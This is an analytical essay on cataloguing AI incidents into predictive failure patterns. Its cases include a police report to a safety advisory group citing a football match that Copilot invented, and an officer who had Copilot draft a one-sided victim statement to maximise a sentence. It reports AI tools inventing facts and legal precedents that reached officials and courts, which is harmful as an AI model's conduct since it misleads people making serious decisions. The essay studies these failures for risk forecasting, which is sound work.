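A library works only if different people would file the same case under the same pattern. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) points out that there are now so many classifications of AI harm that researchers write studies to combine them.

Researchers measure agreement between coders on scales where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. In *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025), engineers sorted service failures into four technical causes with an agreement of 0.89. Paul and Nandy report 0.84 for their 23 failure modes, but only after two rounds of reconciling differences. Jiao and colleagues reached only moderate agreement on the failure modes in incidents involving children, below the usual threshold of 0.80. Most of the steps between a bad summary and a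 bad decision involve people, and coders may find failures that involve people and organisations harder to agree on than narrow technical faults.

Agreement between annotators can also hide a problem with the categories. In *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), a second annotator chose the same class as the author for all 20 incidents, but found some of them ambiguous, including legal advice and citations that an AI had invented. These could belong under hallucination, the cause, or legal liability, the consequence. Annotators wouldn't have to choose if the library were organised by causal path, because hallucination and liability are steps on the same path.

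### How general an entry should be

The label "humans over-trust AI" is useless for prediction, even if everyone agrees that it describes Green's case, because it fits any outcome. If a reviewer misses an error, we can say she over-trusted the tool, and if she catches it, we can say she trusted the tool less that day. The prediction "a clinician misreads an expanded abbreviation" could turn out to be false, but a law firm can't do much with it. Sidhu and colleagues ask whether categories can cover every incident without overlapping and still be specific enough to be informative.

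An entry is more likely to be useful in other fields if it records the reason for the failure and leaves out the profession. In the paediatric trial, clinicians missed most of the wrongly expanded abbreviations but few of the unsupported additions, perhaps because they read the meaning they already knew into the text. If so, other people who review drafts full of their own shorthand should make the same mistake. Social workers use "CP" for child protection, while doctors use it for cerebral palsy. A social worker might not notice that a draft had turned "CP plan" into "cerebral palsy plan", and a teacher who read the file later might believe the child was disabled.

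| Wording | Where it applies | What would contradict it |
|---|---|---|
| People over-trust AI | Everywhere | Nothing |
| Reviewers miss wrong versions of familiar details more often than surprising additions | Wherever reviewers know the subject well | Reviewers miss both equally often |
| A clinician misses a wrong expansion of "MS" | Clinics that use the abbreviation | Clinicians usually catch it |

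A council could test the middle wording by planting 50 wrong expansions and 50 invented facts in practice drafts. If social workers missed 20 of each, the pattern would not hold there.

Such wording depends on a theory about the cause, which may be wrong. Perhaps the clinicians missed the expansions because they were only a few words long, or noticed them but thought they didn't matter. The pattern would then need different wording and might apply to different offices.

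CWE describes flaws at several levels of generality. The out-of-bounds read belongs to a broader class of memory errors and has narrower forms, such as reading past the end of a block of memory. Under CWE's guidance, analysts should classify a flaw at the more specific levels, since the broadest give little help with fixing it. A library of AI failures could similarly have a general entry for errors in summaries, with narrower entries for misread shorthand and for omissions.

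Editors also have to choose terms that will last. Sidhu and colleagues note that a taxonomy based on the technology used before transformers, the design behind today's language models, would now classify most incidents as "other". Entries based on what a tool does and who relies on it should remain useful longer as models change than entries based on how the models work.

### An entry for the AI summary pattern

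An entry for a faulty AI summary that shapes a decision could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Trigger | Someone uses an AI tool to summarise a conversation or a set of records, and a later decision will depend on a detail in it. |
| Mechanism | The tool invents, omits or distorts the detail. Nobody reviews the summary, or the reviewer misses the error. Someone then relies on the summary and makes a worse decision. |
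| Support conditions | Reviewers don't compare the summary with the full source. The decision-maker has little other information. The person described doesn't see the summary in time to correct it. |
| Signs that it does not apply | Staff consult the source before every decision. An opponent has the source and a reason to check it. The text came from a request to find something, so there was no source to summarise. |
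| Observed cases | Medicine: a letter recorded an invented drug habit (incident). Social work: a social worker deleted a false report of suicidal ideation (near miss), and wrong names reached a child's file. None of these is known to have changed a decision. |
| Local measurement | Compare 100 approved summaries with their full sources and count the missed errors of each kind. Then find out who used those summaries and what they decided. |

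The entry lists signs that the pattern does not apply, which keep it from covering every failure. These signs exclude the prosecutor's invented precedent, *R v J*, because it came from an internet search, not a summary. The exclusion is useful because a prosecutor can check a case by looking it up, whereas a social worker has to go back to the recording. The gender slant in care summaries also needs a separate entry, since a reviewer who compared one summary with its source might find no error. If editors included these cases, the entry would look better supported but would give less guidance on what to check.

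The support conditions have to specify which failures each safeguard stops. In *RiskLens*, Tang, Zhang and Huang (2026) describe a tool that compares new AI products with past incidents. They added a field for existing safeguards after users asked for more context, but they point out that a safeguard's existence doesn't show whether it interrupts a particular failure. A council might record "human review" as a safeguard even though its reviewers see only the draft and so can't find most omissions.

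The entry contains no error rate because the council needs to measure its own. A sample of 100 summaries gives only a rough estimate. If the sample contains no missed errors, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, or 300 in 10,000 summaries.

Editors would also have to date the wording of each pattern and record the times when its prediction failed. If an office meets all the support conditions but an audit of 1,000 summaries finds no bad decisions, that result belongs in the entry as much as Green's letter does. If editors add only cases that fit, the entry will look stronger every year whether or not the pattern predicts well.

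### A claim that patterns carry across technologies

Tzortzatou Nanopoulou (2026), in *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, argues that failure patterns from older health algorithms recur with language models. The older cases are a sepsis alarm that missed many patients, an algorithm that underestimated Black patients' needs because it treated past spending as a measure of illness, and a cancer system that reportedly gave unsafe recommendations. (Its maker, IBM, disputed parts of the reporting.) The paper derives five patterns from them:

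- People trusted vendors, institutions or regulators instead of evaluating the system themselves.
- Reviewers followed the required procedures without discussing whether the model worked.
- The systems were more advanced than the people overseeing them.
- There was no report of anyone testing staff's understanding of AI before the system was introduced.
- Gaps in understanding spread and led to clinical failures.

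Tzortzatou Nanopoulou first calls these patterns "hypothetical" but later writes that findings about language models "confirm" them. Those findings include the fabrications that Asgari and colleagues counted in clinical notes. In another study, researchers planted one false detail in each of 300 patient cases, and language models elaborated on it in 50% to 82% of their outputs, depending on the model and prompt. Other studies found that models' recommendations changed with a patient's race or income. These studies are good evidence that language models make mistakes and can be biased, but as the paper describes them, none measured whether a hospital trusted its vendor or whether its staff understood AI, so they don't test the five patterns.

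Some of the patterns were almost bound to appear. According to the paper, no validated test of AI health literacy exists, so no hospital could have given its staff one, including hospitals where AI worked well. The paper examines only failures, so it can't show that any of the five patterns is more common where AI goes wrong than where it succeeds.

The paper's own discussion of bias also suggests that the two technologies caused the same kind of harm in different ways. The older algorithm was biased because of one design choice, and researchers later produced a fairer version. In language models, bias comes from the training data and the model as a whole, and is much harder to remove. An analyst who applied the older case to a language model would look for one badly chosen measure and might not find it.

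The extension to language models therefore redescribes known problems rather than predicting new ones. But the paper presents its wider framework as a hypothesis that needs testing, and part of it could become a prediction. If poor understanding of AI causes failures, hospitals whose staff do better on a practical test of AI knowledge should miss fewer errors planted in AI summaries. If they missed just as many, that would be evidence against the hypothesis.

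### Whether a library improves foresight

No known study has tested whether teams with a pattern library foresee more of the failures that later happen. The closest evidence comes from tools that show people past incidents.

*Farsight* (2024) describes an experiment with a tool that shows developers news reports of AI incidents, along with AI-generated examples of who might use a product and who might be harmed. The 42 participants first listed possible harms from an email summariser without help. They then used the full tool, a simpler version or an existing written guide to think about a different AI feature. Finally, they listed harms from an article summariser, again without help. On average, compared with the first round, people who had used the full tool listed 2.42 more harms, those who had used the simpler version listed 3.00 more, and those who had used the written guide listed 0.14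 fewer.

Seven researchers rated the harms on the later lists as no more likely or severe, on average, than those on the earlier lists. But the raters barely agreed with one another (0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity), so this result is weak. Nobody checked which harms later occurred, so the extra entries could have been correct predictions or false alarms.

The experiment also can't show that the incident reports caused the difference. Participants rated them lower than the tool's other features, and some found them irrelevant or too slow to read. A pattern library might do better because its editors would already have worked out why each case matters, but that is untested.

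Tang and colleagues tried to improve the choice of incidents. For a digital wallet, their tool made a useful connection to a very different product, a chatbot whose users could see other people's private conversations. GPT-4o chose the tool's suggestion over one based on simple text matching in 86.2% of 246 comparisons. However, GPT-4o had also rated the examples used to train the tool, so the tool may have learned to predict GPT-4o's relevance ratings instead of which failures recur. The 21 people who tried the tool rated their risk plans more highly afterwards, but there was no control group, and people may well think a plan has improved because they spent longer on it.

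In *The AI Incident Database as an Educational Tool to Raise Awareness*, Feffer, Martelaro and Heidari (2023) used the database in an undergraduate course to raise awareness of AI harms rather than to predict them. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) reports that this improved students' understanding of the harms and increased their sense of urgency. That urgency may lead students to look harder for harms, but it won't necessarily help them know where to look.

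Researchers could test a library before a group of councils introduced scribes. They could randomly give some teams the library, others the same cases as unsorted stories, and the rest nothing. Every team would have the same time to write a dated list of the failures it expected. A year later, auditors who didn't know what each team had received would check the same number of summaries in every council, then count the hits and false alarms. If teams with the library did no better than teams with the stories, sorting the cases into patterns would have added nothing, though the cases might still be worth collecting.

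## Foreseeing misuse as well as error

Every case in the library entry for faulty AI summaries seems to have been an accident. Nobody suggests that the urologist intended Rebecca Green's letter to mention mushrooms, and the social worker who found a false report of suicidal ideation deleted it. But people can also trust these tools too much, use them for jobs they weren't made for, or use them to deceive. A forecaster who has studied only accidents is better prepared to predict some of these problems than others.

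### Three meanings of misuse

In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley, who studied how people work with machines, defined misuse as over-reliance on automation. A lawyer who signs an AI-drafted letter unread is misusing the tool in this sense, even if she means well. They defined "abuse" as designers and managers automating a task without enough regard for the people who have to work with the result. A council would be doing this if it bought an AI scribe and then left staff two minutes to check each draft. They noted that this kind of abuse can promote misuse, and the council's staff would have little choice but to trust the drafts.

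Misuse can also mean using a tool outside its intended purpose. A social worker might ask a scribe which of two parents is lying, though it was made for writing up visits. In everyday speech, misuse often means deliberate abuse, as when a social worker tells the scribe to make a father sound threatening because she wants a court to remove his child.

A pattern built from accidents covers over-reliance well, because it already includes a reviewer who trusts the draft too much. It only partly covers use outside the intended purpose. If someone asks the scribe whether a parent is lying and a colleague believes the answer, the later steps match the pattern, but the pattern would not have led a forecaster to expect the question.

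Deliberate misuse is harder to foresee than error because the person who should catch a false statement may want it there, and can adapt to any check. Suppose a manager compares 100 of a council's 1,000 AI summaries with their recordings. If 20 of the 1,000 contain accidental inventions, the manager should find about two. But a social worker who knows about the audit can dictate 20 false notes in her car after her visits. Each AI summary would match its recording, so the manager would find nothing wrong even if the sample included all 20.

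Some abuses of tools recur often enough to form patterns. Security researchers have long catalogued attacks on software, and a library of AI failures could likewise include abuse. Its editors would have to start from cases of abuse and revise the entries as people changed their methods.

### A football match that never took place

Policing is another field in which to test the pattern. On 6 November 2025 the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv played Aston Villa in Birmingham without its fans. Three weeks earlier, the city's Safety Advisory Group, which advises on events at sports grounds, had decided to exclude them, mainly on the advice of West Midlands Police. In a later written report to the group, the force said Maccabi's most recent UK match had been against West Ham in November 2023. There was no such match. Cooke (2026) reports that an interviewee from the force called the claim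 "an AI hallucination" from a search with Microsoft Copilot. The source is *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups*, a letter from the chief inspector of constabulary to the Home Secretary.

Several people could have caught the error. A senior commander prepared the report, and someone at the most senior level of the force approved it. But some of the material bypassed the force's intelligence staff, and the commander responsible for intelligence took no part in preparing the report. The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), a report by MPs, found that the force had failed to do "even basic due diligence". The chief constable told the MPs in December that the false match came from "social media scraping" and in January that it came from a Google search. He corrected this in writing six days later. According to the MPs, evidence from the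 force suggests that the use of Copilot was unauthorised and that nobody told him at first.

The AI summary pattern describes most of what happened. A tool invented a fact, reviewers missed it, and officials received it as support for a serious decision. But someone had apparently used Copilot to search for information rather than to summarise a document, and the library entry excludes such cases, as it excludes the prosecutor's invented precedent. A forecaster who followed the entry would have checked police summaries of interviews. Broader wording such as "unchecked AI text reaches a decision-maker" would have covered the football report but given less guidance on where to look.

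The invented match also had less effect than some accounts suggest. The group decided on the ban on 16 October, and the match appeared in the report for its meeting on 24 October, yet OECD's *AI Hallucination in Police Report Leads to Fan Ban and Public Apology* (2026), an entry in its incident monitor, states that the false information led to the ban. The 24 October meeting was supposed to consider the matter afresh, so the match could have helped to keep the ban in place. Other AI output may have influenced the first decision, because the Home Affairs Committee found that a police letter of 10 October already contained claims from an AI search about disorder in Amsterdam, where Maccabi had played Ajax in 2024.

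The report would have been inaccurate even if the AI tool had made no errors. Cooke lists eight inaccuracies and attributes only the invented match to Copilot. Another was the report's claim that 5,000 Dutch officers had policed the Amsterdam match. Dutch commanders told the inspectors that they had deployed 1,200 and had mentioned 5,000 in connection with a match in Paris.

Cooke found no evidence of malign intent in any individual officer. He concluded that confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes, had influenced the force's assessment of the fans. This differs from automation bias, which would have led officers to trust Copilot whatever it produced, including an answer that made the fans look peaceful. Officers with confirmation bias might have checked that answer carefully. If Cooke is right, the pattern needs another support condition,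 that the error agrees with what the reviewer expects. His conclusion also suggests having someone with a different view check the draft. The MPs made a similar point about the force's failure, before the decision, to consult local Jewish fans, who might have seen Maccabi's supporters differently.

In August 2026 the Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC) announced that it was investigating the conduct of five people over the ban. The IOPC (2026) says one of them, a staff member, allegedly took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings.

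### A statement written to lengthen a sentence

A month later, the Court of Appeal in London considered a case in which a police officer had got what he or she wanted from Copilot. *AI-generated statements condemned by the Court of Appeal* (Dolan and Hill, 2026) describes the case, *R v Jerome Gibson*. Gibson had pleaded guilty to causing grievous bodily harm, threatening someone with a blade and two offences of damaging property. For the sentencing hearing, the officer uploaded the transcript of the victim's interview and asked Copilot for the most impactful victim personal statement possible. These statements tell the court how a crime has affected someone. The officer quoted the sentencing guideline, asked for a statement that would meet the category for higher harm, and said the aim was to achieve "the highest sentence" and make the judge weep.

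The judge recognised the result as rhetoric and relied on only two facts from it, that Gibson had worn a balaclava and that the victim feared he intended to kill her. The victim had said both in her interview. The Court of Appeal was satisfied that the statement had not increased the sentence of 44 months, so this ground of appeal failed. But the court called the officer's conduct "deplorable" and said that no police officer should ever prepare a witness statement in this way. The officer no longer does frontline work and is under investigation over this and other cases.

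| Step in the pattern | Football report | Victim's statement |
|---|---|---|
| Source material | Apparently a search, with no single document to summarise | The transcript of an interview |
| Error | Copilot invented a match | Copilot wrote to persuade, as the officer had asked |
| Review | Officers missed the error | The officer wanted the exaggeration |
| Adoption | The force gave the report to the advisory group | The prosecution used the statement in court |
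| Decision | The ban stayed, but the match's influence is unclear | The judge set the rhetoric aside |

The pattern would not have predicted what went wrong with the victim's statement, even though the statement seems to fit it better than the football report does. A conversation went into an AI tool and a document for a court came out, so a forecaster would have expected Copilot to invent or omit something and the officer to miss it. The recommended check, comparing the text with its source, might have found nothing wrong, because a one-sided plea can consist entirely of things the victim said. The football report starts differently from an AI summary, but the pattern describes what happened to it later much better.

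A supervisor would have had to read the officer's instructions to Copilot as well as the statement. Bot Mutiny's *Bureau Trawl Shared With Guardian Finds at Least 25 England and Wales* (2026) describes a case in which a judge examined chat logs to see what an AI tool had produced after a junior solicitor quoted a fictitious statute. A police force could keep the instructions with every AI-drafted statement. This would probably stop officers who rely on nobody looking, but a more careful officer could use a private account or ask only for "a moving statement".

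Well-meant uses of AI can have worse results than deliberate misuse. The officer's secret manipulation failed because the judge saw through it, but eight days after the Gibson ruling, an Arizona appeal court cancelled a 10.5-year manslaughter sentence because of an AI video made as a tribute. *AI gave manslaughter victim a voice but made his killer's sentencing unfair* (Brown, 2026) explains that the dead man's grieving family had shown the judge the video, in which he appeared to forgive the man who shot him. The family openly presented it as artificial. But his sister had imagined the words, and the judge praised the video as genuine and treated the forgiveness as the victim's own. The appeal court could not tell exactly how the video had affected the sentence but found that relying on it had made the sentencing unfair, which led to a new sentencing hearing.

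Other allegations concern the Derbyshire police. IBTimes UK's *UK Police Officer Accused Of Using AI To Create Fake Evidence* (2026) covers an officer there, and TechSpot's *UK detective investigated for allegedly using Microsoft Copilot to make decisions* (2026) reports an investigation into a senior officer. Faking evidence would be deliberate abuse. A detective who lets Copilot make decisions might trust it too much, or might know it is unreliable but want to save time.

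### What the law expects a provider to foresee

Under the EU AI Act, providers need to foresee only "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which Article 3 defines as use that departs from a system's intended purpose but may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. The provider defines the intended purpose in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. Approving a scribe's draft unread is probably misuse in this sense if the instructions require a professional to check each draft, but it may count as ordinary use if they don't mention checking.

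Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk system to manage risks throughout the system's life. The provider must:

1. Identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights when people use the system as intended.
2. Estimate and evaluate the risks of both intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse.
3. Evaluate other risks that appear in data collected after the system goes on sale.
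4. Adopt measures to deal with the risks it has identified.

The duty covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. For example, the maker of a scribe could display the transcript beside each draft but can't give a council's staff more time to read it. Article 9 is also among the high-risk rules that the EU has postponed, and it doesn't apply to British police forces.

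ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, uses a similar definition. Misuse is foreseeable if it can result from readily predictable human behaviour, whether intentional or not, by professionals or laypeople. The manufacturer has to document the intended use and foreseeable misuse, identify the hazards, and estimate and control the risks. It should first try to make the design safer, then add protective measures, and only then rely on safety information and training. A scribe company that followed this order could not just rely on writing "always check the draft" in the manual if a better design would prevent the problem.

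The standard defines harm as injury to health or damage to property or the environment, so an unfairly long prison sentence fits better under Article 9, which covers fundamental rights. The standard may also have little effect on AI scribes in England, which are not regulated as medical devices.

Both approaches start from an intended purpose, which is hard to define for a general assistant such as Copilot. People use it to search and draft, as the police did. But nobody checked the search result, and the officer who wanted a statement had an improper aim. A provider could still have foreseen both problems. Now that the officer's instructions are public, any provider of a drafting tool would struggle to argue that such a request is unforeseeable.

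### Asking people and models to imagine harms

Another way to find uses that nobody has analysed is to ask the people those uses might affect. In *Anticipating Impacts* (2024), Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger had 119 news consumers, technology developers and content creators write scenarios about how generative AI could harm the news. They sorted the scenarios by theme and compared them across the three groups. A police force could do the same with officers, victims and defence lawyers. A defence lawyer might well imagine an officer who wants a tear-jerking statement, because defence lawyers look for overstatement in the prosecution's case.

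Scenarios can also help people think about remedies. For *Simulating Policy Impacts* (2024), Barnett, Kieslich and Diakopoulos used GPT-4 to write scenarios of harm, along with versions in which a law required companies to be open about their use of AI. The 234 people who rated them thought the law would reduce harm to work and well-being but do little about harm to social cohesion and security. These ratings measure what people expect the law to achieve, which may differ from its actual effect.

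Language models can suggest many more possible harms. Tang and colleagues describe several tools that do this, including AHA!, which generates examples of how a system's failures could affect different groups. It combines each group with a type of problematic AI behaviour in a short story, which crowd workers and a language model then complete. Buçinca and colleagues (2023) built AHA! and used it to collect 4,113 harms for five uses of AI. People and the model together produced more varied examples than either did alone. Nine professionals who work on responsible AI found harms they thought they would otherwise have missed, but warned that reviewing such a list could be demanding.

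AHA! starts from AI behaviour that is already problematic, so it should suit accidents better than misuse. Copilot did what the officer asked, so a search for malfunctions could easily have missed the victim's statement. ExploreGen seems more promising for finding misuse because it starts from possible uses and sorts them by the risk categories in the EU AI Act. Herdel and colleagues (2024) tested it on facial recognition with 25 AI practitioners, who rated its risk classifications as 94.5% accurate. Those ratings are not evidence that anyone will use the technology in those ways.

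The output can also stay close to familiar problems. For a tool that detects toxic language, *Farsight* lists possible job losses among moderators, unfair censorship of social media users and police wrongly targeting people as potential terrorists. These harms come from mistakes or ordinary use, not from deliberate misuse, such as a manager using the tool to find and punish employees who complain.

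BLIP collects undesirable consequences from online articles, which avoids implausible inventions but limits it to what somebody has already written about. RiskLens has the same limitation because it matches new products with past incidents.

None of these studies compared its output with later events, so we don't know how well any of the methods predicts misuse. Researchers could start with the existing lists, for example by checking which of the harms AHA! generated in 2023 have since been recorded in the five uses it covered. They would also have to count false alarms, since AHA! listed an average of 823 harms for each use.

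Forecasts of deliberate abuse are also harder to test, because publishing a list of ways to manipulate a court could prompt someone to try them. A police force could instead give its inspectorate a dated copy of the list to compare with misconduct cases a few years later.
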